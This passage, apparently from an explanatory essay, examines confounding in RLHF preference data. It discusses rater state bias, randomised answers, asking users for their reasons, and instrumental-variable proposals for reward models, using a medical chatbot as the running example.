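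Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also change which answers paid raters favour when they judge responses to other people's prompts. They write the reward as *r*(*x*, *y* | *s*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *s* the rater's state. If states vary independently around a normal level, their effects tend to average out over many labels. If most raters are under strain for months, the effects can persist however many labels the developer collects. The data needed to test this hypothesis are usually missing because developers seldom record raters' states.

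A developer can keep users' own questions and randomise the answers instead. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating two answers that differ in only one feature, such as how technical they are, to see how that feature affects people who really have the question. They also want developers to check that each combination of features reaches different groups of users. For the medical chatbot, developers would make sure that enough laypeople with questions about rare diseases compare technical and plain answers.

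### Asking users for reasons and context

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also propose having users say briefly why they preferred an answer. Reasons such as "I'm a doctor" or "I was diagnosed yesterday" would distinguish people whose questions look identical. To reduce the burden on users, the developer could ask for reasons only where the reward model is most uncertain about which features matter. Many users may still not reply. *Feedback by Design* (2026) observes that detailed, well-formed feedback on chatbots is rare.

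People may also make up their reasons on the spot, as they do their preferences. Raters who use the same word can mean different things by it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Tests of consistency will not detect these differences if each rater always uses the word in her own way.

Personal information, such as a user's occupation or past conversations, requires less effort from her, but it captures lasting traits better than passing circumstances. A nurse whose profile marks her as an expert might still want the plain answer on the day she receives her own diagnosis. Even recording the right context helps only if the combinations overlap, as the results at ρ = 1 showed.

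A developer who still doesn't know the context can at least be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used their estimated spread of values to mark down answers that would score well under some hidden aims and badly under others. On the helpful and harmless data, this greatly reduced how often the reward model assigned the higher score to an answer in which a chatbot had given in to a harmful request. The method suits cases where one of the possible aims is dangerous, but it would be less useful for the medical chatbot, where both answers are safe and the developer doesn't know which one the user needs.

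### Looking for a valid instrument

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instrumental variables as a remedy for reward models that favour superficial features, such as length and bullet points. His example of an instrument is a randomly assigned template that fixes an answer's format independently of its content. The estimated effect of answer quality on preference is then

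Cov(template, preference) / Cov(template, quality),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two things vary together.

The random assignment is sound, but the template is unlikely to be a valid instrument. The template has to affect people's preferences only through the quality of the answer, just as water hardness had to affect spending only through people's opinion of their water. But a template changes the format, and Fokoué wants to exclude raters' reactions to format. If the template doesn't change the content, it also barely changes the quality, so the bottom of the fraction is close to zero. Random templates would still be useful in an ordinary experiment to measure how much format affects ratings. Fokoué doesn't test the proposal.

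In their review of earlier work, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention another idea, which is to use an existing reward model as the instrument. If users' aims confounded the ratings that model learned from, its scores would reflect those aims too.

Neither proposal deals with the user's circumstance. An instrument would have to change what people ask without depending on who they are or directly affecting how they rate the answer. A chatbot could show randomly chosen questions on its opening screen. Some laypeople would then ask about rare diseases who otherwise wouldn't have, and their ratings would supply some of the missing combinations. But people who accept a suggested question are probably browsing. Someone who has just received a diagnosis will ignore the suggestions and type her own question, so the instrument would provide the least information about users like her, whose circumstances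 are the most important to account for.
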